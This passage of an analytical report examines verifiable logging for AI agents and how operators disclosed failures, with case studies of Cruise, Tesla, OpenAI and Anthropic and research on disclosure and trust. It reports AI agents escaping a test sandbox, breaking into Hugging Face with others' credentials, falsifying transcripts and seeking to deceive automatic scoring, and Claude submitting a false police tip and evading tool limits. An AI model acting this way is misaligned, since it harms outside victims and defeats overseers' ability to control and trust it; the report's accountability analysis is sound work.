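| March 2013 | Google opens its first log |
| September 2013 | DigiCert is the first authority to adopt the system |
| 2015 | Chrome requires it for new certificates of the "extended validation" type, which involve stricter identity checks |
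| June 2016 | Chrome requires it for all new certificates from Symantec |
| April 2018 | Chrome requires it for all new certificates |
| February 2025 | Firefox begins to require it on desktop computers |

In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle and colleagues (2018) found that only 33 percent of the connections they observed supported Certificate Transparency. The first log had opened five years earlier, and Chrome's general requirement had only just taken effect. Support has since become nearly universal among public websites, because website owners have little reason to buy certificates that trigger a warning in Chrome.

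DigiCert adopted logging voluntarily in 2013, though it may have foreseen what Google would do. Chrome singled out Symantec and made it do the same after Symantec had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. No law required any of these companies to take part, but the browser makers controlled access to nearly all their customers, so their demands had much the same effect as a law.

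The history suggests that logging became widespread only when a gatekeeper refused unlogged certificates, and that a scandal and a good technical design were not enough. AI agents have no single gatekeeper, but payment networks, large customers and software marketplaces could each fill that role for some agents.

The browser's check also deals with missing entries. Chrome rejects any certificate that lacks proof from a log, so an authority can't use an unlogged certificate against Chrome's users. A payment company could likewise refuse any refund request without a witness's receipt for its log entry. The shop's agent then couldn't send an unlogged refund of 250 euros through that company. Website certificates are public, but refund records contain personal data, so the receipt should cover only a hash.

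### Telling a real commitment from a cheap one

Any vendor can easily advertise a "tamper-evident log", because the software is free, takes one line of code to install and adds microseconds to each action. A dishonest vendor can install it too, then rebuild the chain whenever an entry becomes inconvenient. In the disclosure models, buyers can check what a seller reveals. They can't check a chain that only the vendor holds, so they should give it very little weight.

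Some developers of these tools acknowledge the tools' limits. Kuan's launch post, *Show HN*, warns that a chain held by the vendor can't show whether anything is missing, and that detecting gaps requires an outside witness. AERF doesn't claim to stop an operator from signing false statements, and refers to outside observation and published hashes to address that problem. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, states in its documentation for an AI assistant that the audit log is not tamper-evident on the local machine alone, because an administrator can edit or delete events.

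An invented example shows why the witness changes the value of the signal. Suppose a buyer thinks that half of all vendors are honest. If every vendor installs a hash chain, seeing one tells the buyer nothing, and the probability stays at 50 percent. Now suppose that 40 percent of honest vendors accept an outside witness but only 5 percent of dishonest ones do, because the others want to keep the option of editing. The probability that a vendor with a witness is honest is then

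0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89 percent

The buyer can find out which kind of log a vendor has by asking a few specific questions.

| Question | Answer that proves little | Answer that proves more |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the checkpoints? | The vendor or a sister company | A witness that the buyer can contact directly |
| How often does the witness receive one? | On request, or before an audit | At short, fixed intervals since before the contract began |
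| Who writes the records? | Only the harness | The harness and an outside system, with shared reference numbers |
| What does each hash cover? | The type of action and the time | Also the amount, the recipient and the approval |
| Which agent does this apply to? | "Our agent" | Named agents, model versions, tools and dates |
| Who can see the entries in a dispute? | The vendor decides | The contract gives the buyer a right to them for a fixed period |

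The question about the agent follows Zeltser's advice on AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can have one product certified and sell another. Zeltser also suggests asking for the latest quarterly retest results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an internet draft from April 2026, offers wording that a buyer could put in a contract. In the draft, the operator signs a record of each important action, and an independent "evidence custodian" registers the records. This would stop the operator from rewriting a registered record. The custodian can register only what it receives, so the buyer should still ask for a second party to write records.

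A buyer can also test the log during a trial period. It could send the agent ten refund requests, including one that the software should block, and note the time and amount of each. A week later, it would ask the vendor for the ten entries and their inclusion proofs, and check the proofs against the checkpoint obtained from the witness. If the blocked attempt is missing, the log leaves out failures.

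The vendor usually pays the witness, which creates the same conflict of interest as paying its own auditor. A witness's checks are mechanical, so it has less room to favor its customer than a rating agency does, but it could still accept a replacement checkpoint to keep a vendor's business. A buyer worried about this can also act as a witness and have the vendor send it each checkpoint as soon as it is created. Checkpoints are very short messages, so the vendor can hardly object to the expense.

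## What happened after failures when operators opened or withheld their records?

There is no evidence that any operator in the four failures below rewrote its records. The operators got into trouble because they showed only part of a record, failed to find it, or looked at it too late. A verifiable log would have helped with the first two problems but done little about the third.

Two of the cases involve cars and are old enough that courts and regulators have had time to deal with them. The other two date from 2026 and involve AI agents that did things their operators had not intended.

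### Cruise: a video that not everyone saw to the end

Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her, and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and steered the taxi towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

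Cruise held nearly all the evidence, because the taxi's cameras and sensors had recorded what happened and the other driver had fled. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024. That day, Cruise staff played the video in meetings with city, state and federal officials. They had decided to rely on the video rather than describe the events, so they did not mention the dragging. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging and left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

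California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had seen only the footage up to the taxi's first stop. It learned about the rest from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV everything on 3 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the dragging became widely known.

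Cruise faced severe consequences even though Quinn Emanuel found no proof that its leaders had intended to deceive regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an adversarial attitude towards officials.

| Date | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe cars, and misrepresented safety information |
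| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars, and its chief executive resigns | The software's behavior after a collision, and the crisis that followed |
| May 2024 | News media report a settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the pedestrian | Her injuries |
| June 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a state utilities regulator $112,500 | Information withheld from the regulator |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
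| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi business | Cost and growing competition, according to GM |

The three penalties for withholding information total about $2.1 million, much less than the reported settlement. The suspension did far more damage because it halted the driverless service in Cruise's main market. The DMV cited both safety and misrepresentation as grounds for it. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, closed the robotaxi business more than a year after the crash, so the missing footage was at most part of the reason.

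The video was genuine, but the agencies lacked proof of what each of them had received. Hashes and signatures would not have improved the video itself, but if Cruise had sent every agency the full video's hash and length before the meetings, an official whose playback stopped early would have noticed that some of it was missing. Cruise could also have proved that it had held nothing back. The DMV instead found out because another agency had seen more, which is also how two parties discover that an operator has shown them different logs.

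A log could have made a bigger difference if the taxi had sent it directly to regulators. Cruise's staff wrote the crash report and chose what to put in it. They would not have had that choice with an automatic copy of the taxi's event list, which would have had one entry for the first stop and another for the movement after it.

### Tesla: data the company said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing next to the parked car, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

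Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of crash data and deleted its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only easily readable one. A police investigator asked for the data in 2019 and did not get it. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued, Tesla said it did not have the file. About five years after the crash, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer with a hacker's help. The computer's data also showed that the car had sent the file to Tesla, and the company then found it on its own servers. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, while the plaintiffs' lawyers said it had hidden or lost evidence.

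In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and the driver responsible for the rest. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's total of $243 million is about four times the $60 million the plaintiffs had offered to settle for. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which cleared the way for the federal appeals court in Atlanta to hear the case.

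No one can tell how much the missing data cost Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation reflects Benavides's death, Angulo's injuries and Tesla's part in causing them. The $200 million in punitive damages is nearly five times as large, but juries don't explain their figures. The jury could have reached that amount based solely on the plaintiffs' other arguments, that Tesla exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

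If Tesla's server had confirmed each upload with a signed receipt covering the file's hash, and the car had kept the receipt, the plaintiffs could have proved early on that Tesla had received the file. Tesla would then have had to look harder or explain the loss to a judge. The receipt would not have restored the data, which the plaintiffs recovered only because the car's computer survived the crash and they had access to it.

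### OpenAI and Hugging Face: two records of one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, and a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some of them found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four other services.

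Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but didn't know whose agents had carried them out. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, but didn't know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to one of the tests, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
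| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator access to an internal software service, and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
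| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents may be the attackers, and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside organizations publish theirs |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it had finished assessing whether the attack affected customers. The company described how the attacker got in, acknowledged that it did not know which model was responsible, and said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It used AI agents to analyze its log in hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own servers.

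The companies made the connection by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and reported that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Without Hugging Face's log, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognize that the alert of 19 July was part of something larger.

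The first public statement by OpenAI (2026) made the company look more alert than it had been. It said OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the later report says the activity behind it had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and had disclosed it three days before the alert.

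OpenAI soon came under pressure to say more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. In late July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which gave times to the minute and quoted commands word for word, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI added seven points to its own statement at about the same time, but security researchers and executives still wanted more (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI presented further findings at a security conference on 5 August.

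OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure. The report includes some unflattering facts, such as the alerts in June and July, and in it OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's report had no code and none of the agents' actual messages, though OpenAI had shown some of them at the conference. It also left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents, and the company did not answer a question about this.

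OpenAI imposed most of the practical consequences on itself. It stopped the tests, shut down and locked away the research model, and accepted stricter network controls that slowed its research. Its relationship with Hugging Face survived. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the statement of 21 July, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models for defending its systems.

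### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let outsiders examine some of its records. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two people, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined them. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

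OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI requested. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. A regulator or a Hugging Face customer would probably have asked first about OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, but the investigators were not asked to judge any of these.

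OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. It also cut some details about how it had trained and used the research model.

The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a larger set of 1,196, found by searching for agents that had used an unauthorized message board.

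To estimate what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the set covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified parts of some transcripts, although the only falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

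The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI, which ran the agents, said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Hugging Face, the victim, had published more precise times than the investigators received from OpenAI.

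A month before the report came out, METR described what independent investigators should be able to do. The table compares METR's list, as summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what OpenAI allowed.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
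| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Not part of the investigation |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the research model either, because it had cut off access to the model after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented outsiders from testing how the model behaves under other conditions.

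Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

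Even so, the investigation corrected an important part of OpenAI's July account, which said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that the agents could deceive it. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own log, which contained the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

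The investigators called this access "an excellent precedent". Forlini was more critical of what OpenAI itself had published. The two assessments are compatible because the investigators were comparing OpenAI with companies that give outsiders no access, while Forlini was comparing OpenAI's report with the more detailed one from Hugging Face.

In a footnote to their report, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But even an unpaid investigator has a reason to be lenient if they need the company's permission for the next visit. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

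A verifiable log would have strengthened the investigation in several ways:

- **Missing transcripts.** If a witness had held regular checkpoints with the number of recorded runs and actions, the investigators could have counted what they received. They would not have needed to estimate it from 100 messages.
- **Later changes.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so the investigators could not rule out that some messages had changed. Earlier checkpoints held elsewhere would have revealed any change to the messages they covered.
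- **Times.** A checkpoint every minute would have fixed the latest possible time for each action. It would also have made it easier to match OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California. OpenAI says its agents began trying to fetch material from Hugging Face on 8 July, so these may or may not be the same events.
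- **Redactions.** OpenAI could have withheld secret entries while proving how many it had withheld and that the rest were unaltered.

None of this would have stopped the attack. A better log would have given OpenAI more evidence, but it had not yet acted on the evidence it already had. It received warnings on 27 June and 5 July, and it let a test continue after one and resumed testing two days after the other. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time what the communication between the agents meant.

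### Anthropic: a harmless tip and a long delay

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, according to a letter from members of the US Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests.

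That search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts, but the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, staff noticed these tests while collecting transcripts to give to METR, an outside organization, and they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other case as serious.

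The members of Congress criticized Anthropic for refusing to provide information they had requested, and pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

On 9 October, Anthropic released *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which deals with less serious behavior. In some cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In others, it ran commands on a server, got around a restriction on data, or evaded the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

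The Philadelphia police came forward with their own statement. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

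Anthropic had a record of the tip in its transcript, and the website had stored the form. But the police had no reason to connect a piece of spam with an AI company, and they learned of the connection only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and the full interval was 81 days.

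The tip wasted no investigator's time, but it still led to headlines such as *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The police were angry about both the failure and the delay. In a statement, they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families and demanded that the companies prevent false information from reaching law enforcement. Anthropic said it was changing how it trains its models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

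Hash chains would not have shortened the 81 days, because nobody doubts that Anthropic's transcript is genuine. Faster detection would have required a program that checks outgoing requests as they happen and alerts someone when an agent submits a form to a police website. With an identifier in the request, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July.

A verifiable log could have shown how long Anthropic knew before it told the police. The same 81-day delay could mean weak monitoring, if an operator took 79 days to find a problem and two to report it, or secrecy, if it found the problem in two days and waited 79 to report it. If staff had to open a log entry as soon as they discovered an incident, and a witness received a checkpoint that evening, the operator could not backdate the discovery. It could still open the entry late, but its internal messages might then contradict the log.

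### Separating the cost of the failure from the cost of secrecy

The four cases differ in how long the truth took to come out and in who else had evidence.

| Case | Delay | Evidence outside the operator's control |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 11 days until the DMV had the full video | Another agency had seen more of the video |
| Tesla | About five years until the plaintiffs had the data | The car's computer |
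| OpenAI | 8 to 10 days from the break-in to OpenAI's disclosure | Hugging Face's log |
| Anthropic | 81 days until the police knew | The website's stored form, which nobody recognized |

Only Cruise clearly knew the important fact while officials did not. Tesla said it hadn't realized it had the file. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the decisive alert and one day after finding evidence of a link to Hugging Face. It was therefore unaware of its role for most of the delay, and the complaints about secrecy concern what it left out afterwards.

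The consequences of a failure are easiest to separate from the consequences of how the company handled the evidence when a court or regulator gave its reasons. Cruise paid about $2.1 million for giving incomplete or false information, while the settlement with the pedestrian was for her injuries. Tesla's share of the compensation, about $43 million, was for the crash. The suspension of Cruise's permits and the punitive damages against Tesla are far more important, but both were responses to a mix of the failure and the company's handling of the evidence.

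In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the harm from the failure and the harm from late disclosure are both hard to measure. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and replace credentials after the break-in, and would have had to however quickly OpenAI spoke up. An earlier warning could have spared it some of its search for the culprit. Anthropic's failure itself did almost no harm, so the delay probably accounts for much of the anger. Customers' reactions are the least documented part of both cases.

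Regulators also had more power over Cruise. It needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road, so the DMV could stop its business within a day. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable permit to lose when they tested their models. A similar lapse in candor would therefore probably hurt an AI company less, at least until the law changes or a large customer makes access to records a condition of its contract.

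These cases can't show that secrecy generally fails, because an operator that successfully hides a failure never appears in a comparison like this one. Cruise, Tesla and OpenAI could not control the account of what happened because someone else had evidence. The Philadelphia police would probably never have learned the source of the false tip if Anthropic had said nothing. An operator that looks only at the headlines might conclude that Anthropic should have kept quiet.

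That conclusion becomes riskier as more websites, payment companies and model providers log which agent contacted them, because an operator can no longer assume that its transcript is the only evidence. The operator then has more to gain from reporting an incident first and from being able to prove when it found out.

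## What do studies show about disclosure and trust after a failure?

Companies that hide a failure lose more when it comes out than companies that report one themselves, partly because companies tend to hide their worst failures. Experiments and hospital studies give operators some reason to admit mistakes early, but no reason to expect that the benefits of openness will outweigh the losses. Most of this research comes from fields other than AI, mainly cybersecurity, hiring and medicine, and much of it is more than five years old.

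### Share prices after cyberattacks

Four company cases are too few to separate the effect of a failure from the effect of hiding it. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known for at least two days and kept quiet until an outsider exposed the attack. In the other 86, outsiders discovered the attack and the company treated the damage as too small to matter.

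| Type of attack | Number | Share price after 3 trading days | Share price after 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then exposed | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

The figures are average changes relative to the whole stock market, measured from the day before investors learned of the attack. Only the falls after withheld attacks are too large to be explained by chance.

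The withheld attacks were probably worse than the disclosed ones, so secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the difference of almost 3 percentage points after 30 days. On a scale from 0 to 10 based on the type and number of stolen records, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed attacks 4.32. The companies' own damage estimates were also higher for withheld attacks, at 1.81 percent of market value compared with 0.62 percent, though only 32 companies in the two groups published an estimate.

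Managers have a reason to disclose minor attacks and hide severe ones. Amir and colleagues use Dye's model, in which silence is safer when investors don't know whether there is anything to hide. If investors see a 40 percent chance that a silent company is hiding an attack, and such attacks cost 3.56 percent of its value on average, silence costs the company about 1.4 percent. A manager would then disclose an attack that would cost 1 percent and hide one that would cost 5 percent.

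The 40 percent is the researchers' own estimate of how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. They assume that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, so the threshold is twice the average disclosed loss:

2 × 0.72 / 3.56 = 40 percent

Without that assumption, the figure could be as low as 20 percent. It is 69 percent when calculated from the companies' damage estimates instead of share prices.

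The sample can include only those withheld attacks that someone found, which probably widens the gap in severity further. Customers and card companies noticed the theft of card data from the retailer Target before the company confirmed it, but a minor intrusion may never be discovered.

The researchers tried to isolate the effect of secrecy in two ways. Among the 38 companies with damage estimates, withholding was associated with an extra fall of about 2.3 percent in the first few days, but the evidence for this was weak, and weaker still after 30 days. They then compared companies incorporated in US states that require them to report certain breaches to the state's attorney general with companies incorporated elsewhere. The first group withheld 12 percent of attacks and the second 19 percent, a difference that should be unrelated to how bad the attacks were.

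With this second method, the penalty for withholding disappeared, and Amir and colleagues conclude that withholding does not by itself lower share prices. But the estimated effect was plus 20 percentage points over the short period and minus 12 over the longer one, which is too unstable to establish or rule out a penalty.

Without a separate penalty, a manager who cares only about the share price gains from hiding a serious failure whenever it might stay hidden. The companies that withheld news of attacks had fewer financial analysts following them (10 on average, against 14) and had reported more weaknesses in their internal controls. For an AI operator, an outside witness or second writer would matter mainly because it makes a hidden failure more likely to be discovered.

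The study measures what investors thought a company was worth, which is only loosely related to whether customers trusted it. It also doesn't cover operators without a share price, such as a small online shop. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary by the same researchers, companies usually justify their silence by saying the attack was immaterial, but the real reason is probably that lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. AI operators also worry that disclosure will lead to lawsuits.

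### Apologizing for a mistake, denying a lie

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested how an accused person should respond. They showed 200 students a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter mentions a rumor that the applicant understated a client's income on a tax return at her last job. In one version, the rumor is that she didn't know the tax rules, and in the other, that she did it on purpose. She then either apologizes and promises it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

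The apology worked better than the denial when the accusation was about competence, but worse when the accusation was about honesty. This pattern held for the students' view of the job candidate's integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not for two other measures of trust.

Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single event. Even a skilled accountant makes mistakes, so people give little weight to one error and more to the promise to do better. But people assume that an honest accountant never cheats, so they judge an applicant who admits to one deliberate falsehood to be dishonest, and later good behavior hardly changes that judgment.

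In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accounting board, which had commissioned an independent audit. If the audit found her guilty, students trusted her more when she had apologized. If it cleared her, they trusted her more when she had denied the accusation. Both results held for all five measures of trust.

This helps explain how hiding a record can turn a failure of competence into one of honesty. Suppose the shop's agent refunded 400 euros by mistake. If the shop admits this, the customer may still believe that the agent gets most refunds right. If the shop instead insists that the agent proposed 40 euros, and the model provider's copy later shows 400, the customer has caught the shop lying and has a reason to doubt everything else it says, including its log.

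An operator can face the same suspicion after an honest mistake, which is how Tesla explained its missing crash data. With a checkpoint held by a witness, an honest operator can at least disprove the accusation that it rewrote its log, which may be the hardest kind of accusation to recover from.

When the audit in the experiment found that the applicant had deliberately falsified the return, students thought badly of her whether she admitted it or falsely denied it, and on most measures their ratings were almost the same. An operator that has already done something dishonest may therefore expect a denial to do little further damage to trust. Courts can still punish the lie separately, as happened to Cruise.

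An apology for something the applicant hadn't done also reduced trust once the audit cleared her. The shop should therefore read its log before accepting blame for what may have been the payment company's fault, but it can say immediately that it is investigating.

The participants were students who judged a fictional stranger, and neither response fully restored the trust the accusation destroyed. It is also unclear how well the results apply to companies. Fuoli et al. point out that crisis communication researchers have generally recommended that companies apologize, while the experiments that favor denial after an accusation of dishonesty were about trust between individuals.

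### Telling the bad news first

Researchers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging information before someone else does. The idea comes from the courtroom. In mock trials, jurors found a defendant more credible and were less likely to convict when the defense brought up the incriminating evidence before the prosecution did.

For companies, the benefit of self-disclosure seems to depend on reputation. In *Softening the blow* (2013), bad news affected consumers considerably less when some companies disclosed it themselves than when a third party did, but for companies with a good reputation, the source made no difference. Self-disclosure worked by making consumers see the company as more trustworthy, which may be why companies they already trusted gained nothing. A little-known AI startup might therefore benefit more from reporting its own incidents than an established firm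 would.

In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder (disclosing a crisis before others do) was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. An incident report that keeps praising the operator's transparency could draw attention to its persuasive purpose. A plain account of times, causes and the number of people affected seems safer, although the experiment did not compare report styles.

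An operator can use this strategy only if it learns of the failure before anyone else. OpenAI had already lost that chance by the time it traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. Good monitoring therefore matters at least as much as a willingness to disclose.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

Medicine offers the longest real-world test of admitting failures. American hospitals traditionally told doctors to say little after an error and left the matter to lawyers. In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate malpractice claims, admit any errors it found, and offer compensation for them. If it found no error, it explained why and defended itself, in court if necessary. By February 2003, it had tied the program to its patient safety work, and it also investigated injuries that its employees reported.

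*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Claims that led to a lawsuit | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Claims without a lawsuit | 4.90 | 3.77 |
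| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The first three rows exclude the transition period from July 2001 to February 2003. Lawsuits fell by almost two thirds, and total liability costs fell by 59 percent relative to the hospital's revenue. The drop in claims without a lawsuit could be due to chance.

The fall in claims is more impressive than it looks, because disclosure could have raised the number. The count included cases that the hospital itself had started by disclosing an error. The rate had also been stable before 2001 and began to fall only afterwards.

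The study has no control group, however, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The hospital also employed its doctors and owned its insurance company, so it could make an offer without negotiating with several insurers. Kachalia and colleagues conclude that the hospital introduced the program without raising its total claims and costs, but they do not claim that the program caused the decline.

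A later study did have a comparison group. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had a similar program with hospitals that did not. It reported better trends in new claims and legal defense costs at some of the four, and worse trends at none.

LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, reject both conclusions. They worked from the published tables and focused on one of the two large teaching hospitals:

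- **Different starting points.** On three of six measures, the hospital's trend already differed from that of the comparison hospitals before the program began, so the comparison group was a poor guide to what would have happened without it.
- **The wrong test.** The original analysis found a significant change at the hospital and no significant change in the comparison group, and treated this as a difference between the two. A change that isn't statistically significant need not be zero. When LeCraw and colleagues compared the changes directly, none of the six differences was significant.
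- **An early jump.** The original estimates implied that compensation costs roughly tripled as soon as the program began, relative to the comparison hospitals. Looking only at the later trend hid this.

LeCraw and colleagues support these programs and have studied one at Erlanger, a hospital system in Tennessee, so they had no obvious motive to play down the benefits. *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that legal claims at Erlanger fell by 66 percent after the program started in 2009. When staff explained a medical error to patients and families, an apology alone resolved 43 percent of cases, even though 60 percent of those patients had a lawyer.

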